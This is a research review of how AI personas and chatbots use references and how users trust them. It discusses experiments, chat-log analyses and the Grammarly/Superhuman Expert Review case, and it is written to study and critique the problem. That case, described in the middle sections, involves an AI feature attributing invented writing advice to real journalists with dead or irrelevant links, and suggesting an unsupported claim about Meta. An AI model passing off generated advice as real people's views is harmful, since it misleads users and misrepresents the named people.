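When an AI declines to answer, it may also leave people's own doubts intact. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people questions chosen so that an AI's advice would be wrong. Having access to the advice almost eliminated their willingness to leave a question unanswered, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying people for accuracy and penalizing errors reduced the effect but did not remove it.

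Marcoccia and colleagues compared wrong advice with no AI at all, so they didn't test an AI that declines to answer. But if a fluent answer makes people forget that they don't know, an uncertainty mark probably comes too late, because the answer is already on the screen. A designer could still put Ruth's three dollars into a pricing plan, even if they remember that the figure was marked orange.

A persona that sometimes declines to answer may also make its remaining answers look better supported than they are. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, some participants grew suspicious of answers without links because other answers had them. Users of a persona could conversely assume that any answer it gives has passed a check. Sycamore's personas declined often but still made their unfounded request about genome browsers.

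Kaate and colleagues propose a stricter check, in which the AI evaluates each reply in a second pass and rephrases it until it is based on real data. This could make things worse, because the statistic about false information was already based on real data, and an instruction to keep rewriting gives the persona no way to stop. In the second pass, the AI should test whether the data answers the question and refuse to answer if it doesn't.

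Related evidence can still be useful, especially to a designer deciding what to ask real customers next. But users did much worse when an admission came with a plausible answer, so the refusal should probably appear alone, with the related material behind a button. For the delivery question, the pharmacy's designer would see "No customer comments on paying for delivery" and could then open the 130 messages about prices.

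## What happens in deployed products

Records of everyday use show what people do when nobody has set them a task, though they are messier than experiments, in which people judge answers a researcher has prepared. The largest relevant record covers ordinary chatbots. The best-documented persona product is Grammarly's Expert Review, which gave writing advice under the names of real people until the company withdrew it in March 2026.

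### Mentioning a source and showing one

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Some came from conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public. The rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their chats with researchers. Biswas and Lin did not analyse personas separately.

A language model classified 368,644 of the pairs as eligible for the main analysis, meaning that the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Of these answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, and only 1.46% contained any kind of link or source record that the data preserved.

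In these records, wording that suggests evidence barely predicted whether an answer contained a link. The correlation between the two was 0.03, which implies that about 1.8% of the answers that invoked an authority contained a web address, compared with 1.1% of those that didn't. An expert persona that says "the guidelines recommend" may likewise provide no link to them.

The 31.9% figure is probably too high. Software found the wording by matching phrases, and only two-thirds of the roughly 20 matches a reviewer checked were correct. At that rate, about 21% of answers invoked an authority, or 16 such answers for every web address. The software may also have missed some cases, and nobody measured how many.

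The 1.33% figure is harder to correct because the records often lack the links that users saw. The saved ChatGPT and Gemini conversations have no source field comparable to those in the other two services' records. Perplexity is a search engine built around cited sources, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a written web address. Its records have separate source fields, but these were empty for 39.8% of the answers that seemed to cite something. The public conversations also go back to April 2023, when chatbots searched the web much less often. So the study shows that the two kinds of support don't always occur together, but it doesn't show that almost 99% of answers reached users without a source.

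### What users did next

Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the qualifying answers. Biswas and Lin call a reply a check if it asks for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), and a challenge if it asserts an error or offers a different answer. After accepting one answer, users responded to the next with a challenge 10.1% of the time and a check 8.2% of the time. Users usually need some knowledge of the subject to challenge an answer, so those who most need a reference are the least able to do so.

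This 28.7% can't be compared with the share of people who opened sources in the laboratory, because the records don't show clicks. Someone who opened a link, found that it supported the answer and carried on would count as having accepted it without scrutiny. People who checked a source and then left would not appear, since every pair needs a reply.

The model's labels add further uncertainty. One person reviewed 200 replies of each kind and agreed with the model on 81% of acceptances, 89% of checks and 92% of challenges. The true rate of scrutiny could be between about 26% and 42%, depending on what the mislabelled replies were.

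Scrutiny also varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, but 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. People can run code and see it fail, but they have no such test for writing advice, which is a reason to expect little scrutiny of a product like Expert Review.

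Biswas and Lin found that users were 1.73 times as likely to check an answer rather than accept it, and 1.86 times as likely to challenge it, when it included a web address. These figures are adjusted for the platform, the topic and other features of the conversation. They don't establish that links make people more careful, because a user who already doubted the AI may have asked for a source, received a link and remained doubtful.

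Some evidence supports this second explanation. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question or dispute an answer if they had done so with the previous one. Within individual conversations of five or more qualifying exchanges, however, the difference was close to zero. Users were evidently more sceptical throughout some conversations, and links may have been more common in those. Among the public conversations alone, the association between links and checks was also too weak to distinguish from chance.

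The same caution applies to refusals. In conversations that began with a search for information, a refusal raised the likelihood that users would challenge the chatbot rather than accept its response by a factor of 2.93, and the likelihood that they would check the response rather than accept it by a factor of 1.83. A persona that declines to answer might provoke the same objections. But the software counted any declined request as a refusal, whatever the reason, and people may object less when a persona cites a lack of data than when a chatbot won't help them.

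### Advice under borrowed names

Grammarly launched Expert Review for paying customers in August 2025. The company renamed itself Superhuman that October and kept Grammarly as the name of its writing assistant. On 4 March 2026, the magazine Wired reported that the feature was giving advice under the names of dead professors. Journalists then tried Expert Review on their own drafts and saw their colleagues' names. Bonifield (2026) recounts in *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga* that the names of four people at the technology site The Verge appeared almost at once.

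A user couldn't request a particular reviewer. According to Angwin (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, the feature first announced that it was finding experts, then that it was applying ideas from them, and then placed short comments beside the draft under their names. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, was one of the people named, and her complaint describes the screens as part of a lawsuit against the company. Together with what reporters saw, it gives a fairly full picture:

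| Part of the feature | What users saw | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Progress message | "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" | Whether Angwin had taken part |
| Short comment | A name, a checkmark icon and a tip such as "Sharpen the opening" | What the checkmark meant |
| Full suggestion | Advice "inspired by" the person, sometimes with the title of a work | Which part of the work, if any, contained the idea |
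| Disclaimer | No affiliation with Grammarly and no endorsement by the expert | Who or what had written the advice |
| Source link | Often a dead link or an unrelated article | Whether the expert had ever given such advice |

The disclaimer was accurate, but readers could still take the suggestions for real quotations, since a newspaper can quote an economist who has no affiliation with it and doesn't endorse it. A sentence such as "An AI wrote this, and Julia Angwin has not seen it" would have ruled that out.

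Accounts differ on how easily users could find the disclaimer. Newton found one a few hundred words down a support page, and Bonifield describes a "subtle" one in the side panel. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that it appeared at the top and bottom of the panel. These accounts could all be true, but none shows how many users read the disclaimer.

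Readers can also interpret "inspired by" in different ways. In the comments on Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026), one reader took it as a conventional sign that the named person had not authorised the work, as with a film "inspired by a true story". Another objected that the feature had attached specific names to specific pieces of advice. A user who read the phrase as the first commenter did would have been harder to mislead, but two comments don't show which reading is more common.

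Some source links opened but were no help. Bonifield found links to archived copies of The Verge's paywalled articles, which contained no editing advice. Reporters also found links to spam copies of real pages. A user who checked only that an archived article existed and carried the right byline would have been reassured, even though the article did not support the suggestion.

### One suggestion about a headline

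Expert Review imitated Nilay Patel, among others. Patel edits The Verge and interviewed Mehrotra about the feature. Under Patel's name, it had suggested adding "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline to make it more urgent and show why a product launch mattered. Patel rejected the advice in the interview, saying, "I've literally never said anything like that." This example is useful for examining the four things a reference might establish.

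Even with a perfect link, support for the suggestion would be hard to find. The feature relied on published work, so at most it could link to an article by Patel with an urgent headline. That article, like *Bad Blood*, the book cited beside John Carreyrou's supposed advice, would show a technique in use without showing that the writer recommends it. In many newsrooms, writers don't write their own headlines anyway.

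Patel and Mehrotra largely agree on whether the suggestion was Patel's own. Patel had an obvious grievance, but is also the best available witness to what Patel tells writers. Mehrotra did not defend the suggestion, and told The Verge that it is very hard to work out how someone edits from their published articles. That applies to every journalist and author in the feature, since it relied only on their finished work.

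Showing that an edit is typical of an editor would require a record of many of that editor's edits, and most edits are invisible by the time an article appears. Newton describes working on a colleague's column about a protest at OpenAI. They considered tightening the opening, cutting some of the exposition and using the protest to explore a wider backlash against AI. A reader of the published column alone could not tell what Newton had cut or which ideas had come from Newton. Marked-up drafts could show what Patel usually asks for in a way that published articles can't.

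The last step applies a general preference to this headline. Even an editor who loves urgent headlines might leave this one alone if the launch was a minor update. The suggestion was only sound if the launch mattered, and no link to Patel's past work could show that. The draft and facts about the product would be better evidence.

The advice might still have been useful to somebody. Writing advice is unusual in that users can try it and compare the drafts without knowing anything about the supposed adviser. Newton thought the imitation of John Carreyrou's suggestion to add more sensory detail was reasonable but bland, and saw no reason to put Carreyrou's name on it. If users can judge the result directly, the name mainly gives them a reason to accept the tip before they have judged it.

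Trying out a suggestion is less safe when it introduces a factual claim. Expert Review had a button that inserted an example of the advice into the draft. In a New York Times passage quoted by Language Log, Angwin describes a sentence that Grammarly apparently thought she would suggest. It began "Could Meta be quietly leveraging this intimate information", and went on to suggest that Meta was using it for advertising. A reporter would need evidence before printing that, even as a question. A link to Angwin's earlier work might show that she investigates such practices, but not that Meta was doing this. If a user inserted the sentence, readers of the article would presumably not see the link or the disclaimer.

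### The company's explanation and the lawsuit

Superhuman described the names and links as attribution. Mehrotra told The Verge that every suggestion had a clear link to the work that inspired it, and that products should credit the people whose work they use. The reporters' tests contradict the claim about clear links. Crediting a source is good practice when the idea came from that source, but here a model produced advice that the named person had not given, and the credit made the advice look better founded than it was.

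The names came from widely used language models. According to Mehrotra, the feature worked as if a user had asked a chatbot to recommend the most useful reviewers for a draft, choose their most interesting works and base its feedback on those. Audits of invented citations have found that a model recalling a title from memory can easily supply the wrong address for it, which may explain some of the faulty links. Bonifield reports that another executive told The Verge the experts appeared because their work was public and widely cited. A model is likely to have learned a lot about a widely cited writer, but that has little to do with whether it can predict how the writer would edit a draft.

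Mehrotra compared Expert Review with what people already do in ChatGPT or Claude. Newton partly accepts the comparison, since a chatbot will also edit "the way Casey Newton would" without his permission or any disclaimer. But a person who types that request knows the result is an imitation. Expert Review chose the names itself and presented them as experts it had found, so its users had less reason to realise they were reading an imitation.

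The company first offered to remove people who asked by email. On 11 March 2026 it disabled the feature, and Angwin sued in a federal court in New York the same day. Times Higher Education quotes Mehrotra as saying that the company announced the withdrawal before the suit and considers the claims to be without merit. As of June 2026, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the case page on the legal news service Law360, listed no coverage after the filing, and the case appears to be pending.

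The suit is unlikely to settle whether the references misled anyone, because Angwin's legal claims concern the commercial use of people's names without their consent. She alleges that Superhuman designed the feature so that customers would believe the experts were involved, but for her first claim she has to show that the company used her identity to its own advantage without her permission, and that this injured her. A court could decide that without considering whether the advice was good or whether any user believed it came from her.

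### What would show that the names and links mattered

The Expert Review case shows that a company with about 40 million daily users can release a persona product whose references fail, and that the failure can go unreported for more than six months. It can't show how often the references failed, because the journalists tried a limited number of drafts, mostly articles about technology, and had good reason to write about the worst results.

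It also leaves open why nobody complained sooner. Mehrotra told The Verge that very few people used the feature, which may be the reason, but users may also not have opened the links, or may have opened them and not minded. John Kaag, a philosopher quoted by Times Higher Education, says that Grammarly used scholars' names to make its feedback feel more credible. That is plausible, given how a persona's supposed background affected trust in the experiments, but no published figures compare how often users accepted the same tip with and without a name.

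Mehrotra said that Superhuman had logged users' interactions with the feature, although not by expert. If the logs include insertions and the links shown, analysts could compare how often users inserted suggestions with working links and with broken ones. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because a model that has little information about an expert may produce both a worse link and worse advice.

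A randomized trial would avoid that problem. Editors would first rate each tip as sound or unsound. The company would then show some users a tip alone, others the same tip with a name, and others the tip with a name and a link. The trial would measure the gap between how often users accept sound tips and how often they accept unsound ones. If users accept about half of all tips, each version would need about 6,300 tips, half of them sound, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in that gap. It would need more if the same people judged several tips. A product of Grammarly's size could collect that many quickly.

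### A persona that quotes its subject

Rebind, the reading service that quotes contracted scholars, comes closer to meeting the requirements for a well-founded persona of a real person. Kaag spent 30 hours recording commentary and answers to questions about Thoreau's *Walden*. Readers can discuss the book with a chatbot that draws on the recordings.

The description comes from Kaag, who made a chatbot for the company, and Times Higher Education did not test the product. An independent examiner could ask the chatbot 100 questions about *Walden*, 50 with answers in the recordings and 50 without. The chatbot should answer the first 50 with quotations that match the recordings and decline to answer the rest. The examiner would also have to judge whether each quotation answers the question. For example, Kaag might have said that solitude helped Thoreau to write, and the chatbot could repeat this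 word for word to a reader who asked whether solitude would help with grief.

Superhuman has made a similar change, and Mehrotra told The Verge that experts can now build their own assistants for its platform and receive 70% of the revenue. These experts could supply the evidence that Expert Review lacked, such as drafts with an editor's comments. But if Patel took part and the model wrote new advice, users would still need to know whether they were reading one of Patel's edits or the model's prediction of one.

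## Studies of professionals working with personas

Six studies from 2024 to 2026 asked people what they wanted from personas, observed how they used them, or did both. Unlike most of the experiments on references, all six used personas, but they were small, and two recruited students or householders instead of professionals. None recorded how many sound and unsound suggestions people accepted.

### What people ask for

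Truss tested PersonaCite, which bases its personas on customers' posts, in a three-month project inside a company. Fourteen people tried it and gave their views in calls of 30 to 60 minutes. Two were designers, one was a user researcher, and the others worked in product management, consulting, social media and similar fields.

The professionals liked getting a reaction to an idea before anybody had built it, which one product director said "fundamentally changes how fast we can iterate". They also wanted citations, traces back to the original posts, and scores showing how confident the system was. One, whose team would lose trust if it called something proven and was wrong, said "I need to know that it's true". For this person, a reference would serve partly to protect their credibility with colleagues.

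The experts welcomed PersonaCite's disclosure of missing data, but worried that a persona might slightly overstate its evidence or present one person's opinion as a pattern. A link to a genuine post doesn't rule out either problem. Several experts also wanted to know what caused customers' reactions, which a post may not reveal.

Truss reports that sources and admissions of missing data improved "appropriate trust calibration". The interviews can't show this, because trust is well calibrated when people trust accurate replies more than inaccurate ones, and Truss did not check which replies were accurate.

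Students, too, asked for references in a study of group discussions about ethics. In *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), 45 science and engineering students in South Korea discussed a contact lens with a camera that records the wearer's memories. Three personas joined each group of three students: a social-welfare student who spoke up for excluded people, a philosophy student who stressed duties, and an engineering student who stressed practicality.

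The students expected sources from the personas but not from one another. "Without references, I cannot trust it," said one. They saw their classmates as people to learn with, but using ChatGPT had led them to expect links from an AI. They also wanted detailed expert reasoning, although Seo and colleagues had introduced the personas as undergraduates. "We only talk about the opinions, but not the reasoning behind them," one complained. The lack of reasoning was partly due to the 150-character limit on each message.

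Longer reasoning might not have improved the students' judgement. Seo and colleagues warn that people may mistake fluent reasoning for expertise. In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, explanations led people to accept more answers, both wrong and right.

A source could have helped in at least one case. The social-welfare persona suggested putting an LED in the lens, and a student who thought this made no sense trusted the persona less. The student would have forgiven a human welfare student for not knowing better. But engineers have built prototype contact lenses with LEDs in them, so the student was wrong to think the idea made no sense.

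### What people do with the evidence

Researchers in an older study, *PersonaFlow* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), used sources mainly to check whether a persona had understood their topic. The 21 researchers developed research questions with expert personas that a language model had invented to suit each question. Each persona came with papers from an online database, which the system used to write a critique in the persona's role.

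One participant, who worked on cancer, trusted the system more after seeing papers they had just read. They then explored "Spatial Gene Profiler", a persona slightly outside their field, because some of its papers were relevant to their research. Another participant, who wanted to design an assistant for smart glasses, found none of the papers interesting and noticed that they didn't mention AI. This participant added "AI LLM" to the question and got three new personas, two of them helpful.

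These are sensible uses of a reading list. A familiar paper is good evidence that the system has found the right field, but it doesn't show that the persona's critique follows from the paper. Judging by familiarity also favours personas that agree with the user. One participant trusted a critique "because it aligns with what I know", and Liu and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. They didn't assess the quality of the papers.

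Another participant described a persona as a "CS Professor at Stanford", expecting a reputable professor to recommend only reputable sources. The title gave the persona more authority but didn't add any check on its sources. The system ranked papers by how closely they matched the research question, so the title could at most have changed the search terms.

Participants rated critiques as more relevant and helpful after working with several personas than after working with one. Since everyone worked with one persona first, practice or a better research question could explain the higher ratings.

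Pictures of real products can also look like evidence about customers. In *Personagram*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professional product designers to design a chair for schoolchildren and a helmet for older adults. The designers chose from 1,000 personas based on US census data. They chatted with the personas for one task and used Personagram for the other. In Personagram, a language model lists products a persona might like, finds photographs of them, and extracts features, such as a curved handle, for the designer to reuse.

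Eleven of the 12 designers preferred Personagram. The group also rated it more transparent than the chat (5.33 against 3.92, p = .026). This difference is less certain than it looks, because only two of the 16 ratings differed significantly.

One designer trusted Personagram because it gave "objectively true things about the product", such as that it was made of metal. The photograph of the product may well show that, but it doesn't provide the evidence the designer needed about what older people want. The language model had only guessed that the persona would like the product, and the persona was itself artificial.

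Another designer dismissed the chat's product suggestions as "some random things" that didn't reflect what all eight-year-old boys like. This designer and others found Personagram more trustworthy, although both versions used the same language model. Presentation evidently affected trust, even when the suggestions had no better basis. Kim, Li and colleagues warn that product examples can create misplaced confidence if they are out of date or unrepresentative.

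Figures about a whole group are better evidence of what is typical, but they are awkward for a persona to say. Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *AI representing personas representing user groups*, observed 56 people, mostly researchers and engineers, using Linda and Mark, the personas built from the Pew survey on AI. Participants had to decide whether a persona's group would be a good market for a company's AI products. Kaate and colleagues appear to have analysed the same sessions, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

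The personas often quoted percentages, such as that 81% of the group would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. Half of the participants (28) found such figures confusing. One learned that the group was 52% male and asked, "Is that persona changing gender?" Others used the figures to avoid a stereotyped view. A language model identified the confused participants, and a researcher checked those it flagged but apparently not the rest, so the true number could be higher.

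One participant spotted a persona's mistake because the reply gave percentages alongside its claim. The persona claimed that most of its group found an idea unacceptable, but its own figures were 55% acceptable and 43% unacceptable.

Another participant excused a persona's contradictions by saying, "It's actually what makes it human," an excuse that wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. Participants also showed little concern about invented answers, and Salminen and colleagues attribute this to the personas' basis in survey data. That lack of concern was misplaced, because invented answers misled some users in Kaate and colleagues' analysis.

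Salminen and colleagues suggest having personas say "most people in this group" and give exact percentages on request. This would sound more natural, but "most" can mean 51% or 95%. Printing the percentage beside the reply would keep the reply natural and still show how typical the persona's view is.

### Why wanting references is weak evidence that they help

Truss's interviews show that professionals want sources, but not how often they would follow them or what they would notice if they did. Asking for a reference is easy, but checking one takes time, and participants in most of the experiments with ordinary chatbots seldom checked references.

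People's opinions of a persona can also differ from how they use it. In Seo and colleagues' study, students rated their classmates above every persona for contribution, diversity of ideas and influence. Yet they put 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the personas, more than the 60% expected from the number of personas and classmates available. They found it less awkward to question an AI. Similarly, PaperTrail lowered researchers' trust but did not clearly change how much of the AI's draft they kept.

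People may want references for reasons other than judging reliability themselves. The students were used to getting them from ChatGPT. Truss's expert wanted to avoid losing colleagues' trust. One of the Personagram designers, who normally receives personas from a research team, felt responsible for making sure a design could be defended. References may serve that purpose well if somebody else checks them, but otherwise they may just make a weak idea easier to defend.

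Seo and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that giving the personas citable sources could increase students' trust and improve their ratings. Even if they are right, more trust would be an improvement only where the personas were reliable.

### Helping to build a persona

People may also trust a persona more because they helped make it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 UK householders help build AI agents that answered questions about home energy on their behalf. A language model first wrote a description of each person based on their survey answers about their values, personality and home. In an interview planned for an hour, each person corrected the description, tested the agent and refined it. The person and the agent later separately answered questions about the same five scenarios, including one on charging an electric car.

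Most participants came to believe their agents represented them well, and some felt the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But the agents' answers only partly matched the participants' own. The agents were also more like one another than the participants were, and their answers were more decisive and more abstract. Fell argues that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine". People correct the mistakes they can see, which may make them confident in answers they haven't checked.

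The explanation is plausible, but every participant helped to build an agent, so the study can't show that taking part caused the trust. People might trust any fluent description of themselves. A mismatch between an agent's answer and a person's also may not be the agent's error, because many people have no settled views on home energy and might answer differently on another day. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to refine their agents and give the rest unrefined ones, then compare each group's confidence in its agents with how well those agents predicted the group's answers.

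If people can misjudge an agent that represents them, a designer will probably find it even harder to judge Ruth, the invented pharmacy customer. Fell's participants could compare the agent with their own opinions. A designer in their thirties who edits Ruth's profile until she sounds right may only be making her match their idea of a 72-year-old.

Liu and colleagues suggest that letting users edit personas gives them a sense of control, which could reduce overreliance. Participants who edited personas more reported more control and better recall of the ideas, but their trust and reliance did not detectably differ. Those who edited their research questions more reported relying less on PersonaFlow, perhaps because they were dissatisfied with the questions it had generated. Editing a persona's output may therefore do more to keep users critical than editing the persona itself.

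Truss developed PersonaCite with the experts, which may also have affected their interviews. Their requests led to the source links and the notices of missing data, and they then praised both features. The features may be useful, but people also tend to be pleased when a developer has done what they asked.

### Traceable evidence or provocation

Truss calls for every claim a persona makes to rest on customers' posts that designers can trace, which makes the persona a way to query those posts. Kim, Li and colleagues argue instead that personas needn't represent people precisely in the early stages of design, as long as they offer distinct viewpoints that provoke ideas. Designers can then judge those ideas on merit. Truss also recommends personas for exploration, so the disagreement is mainly about how much evidence exploration needs.

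The case for using persona suggestions as provocations is strong when they contribute design ideas. One designer using Personagram did not know what problem to solve for children until the extracted features led them to early education. Another got an unexpected idea from Pokémon cards. Neither needed a source, because a designer can sketch an idea and see whether it works.

Sources can't replace that judgement either. In the chat version, child personas asked for a swivel chair, and a designer rejected the idea as dangerous. A link to a real child who wanted one would have made the request more credible, but it wouldn't have made the chair any safer.

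Personas also have to be provocative for this defence to work. Seo and colleagues' personas accepted almost everything the students said, even when it conflicted with their assigned ethical outlook, and citations alone would not have fixed this. The students had hoped for objections, partly because criticism from an AI hurts less than criticism from a classmate.

Designers can't easily judge a suggestion on its merits when the question is what people want, which is often why they consult a persona. They can test whether a chair tips over without knowing who suggested it, but to learn whether older people would wear a helmet, they have to ask some of them. Designers can also easily end up using a provocation as evidence. For example, one designer wanted to use Personagram to talk clients out of their assumptions about their customers. The designer would then be countering the client's guess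 with a language model's guess, illustrated with photographs.

Whether a contribution needs traceable evidence therefore depends on whether users can judge it by trying it out:

| What the persona contributes | Can users judge it by trying it out? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A design idea: "Try a login without a code" | Yes | A trial that includes security |
| A group's view: "People my age give up at the code screen" | No | Customers' own words and a count of how many agree |
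| A factual claim: "Grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin" | No, or not safely | A reliable medical source |
| A named person's advice: "Carreyrou would add sensory detail" | The advice, but not whose it is | Carreyrou's own words, or no name |

Many suggestions combine a claim about customers with a design idea. When Ruth says that people her age give up at the code screen and that the pharmacy should drop the code, the designers can treat dropping the code as an idea to try, but they need evidence that people her age give up there. If they judge the whole suggestion on merit, they may accept the claim about customers because they like the design.

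Requiring a quotation for everything would also prevent a persona from raising subjects that no customer has mentioned in a post, such as same-day delivery. That is right when the pharmacy wants to know what customers think, but unhelpful when it is looking for ideas. Ruth could instead offer a question, "Would older customers pay for same-day delivery?", which makes no claim about them. The pharmacy could then ask its customers.
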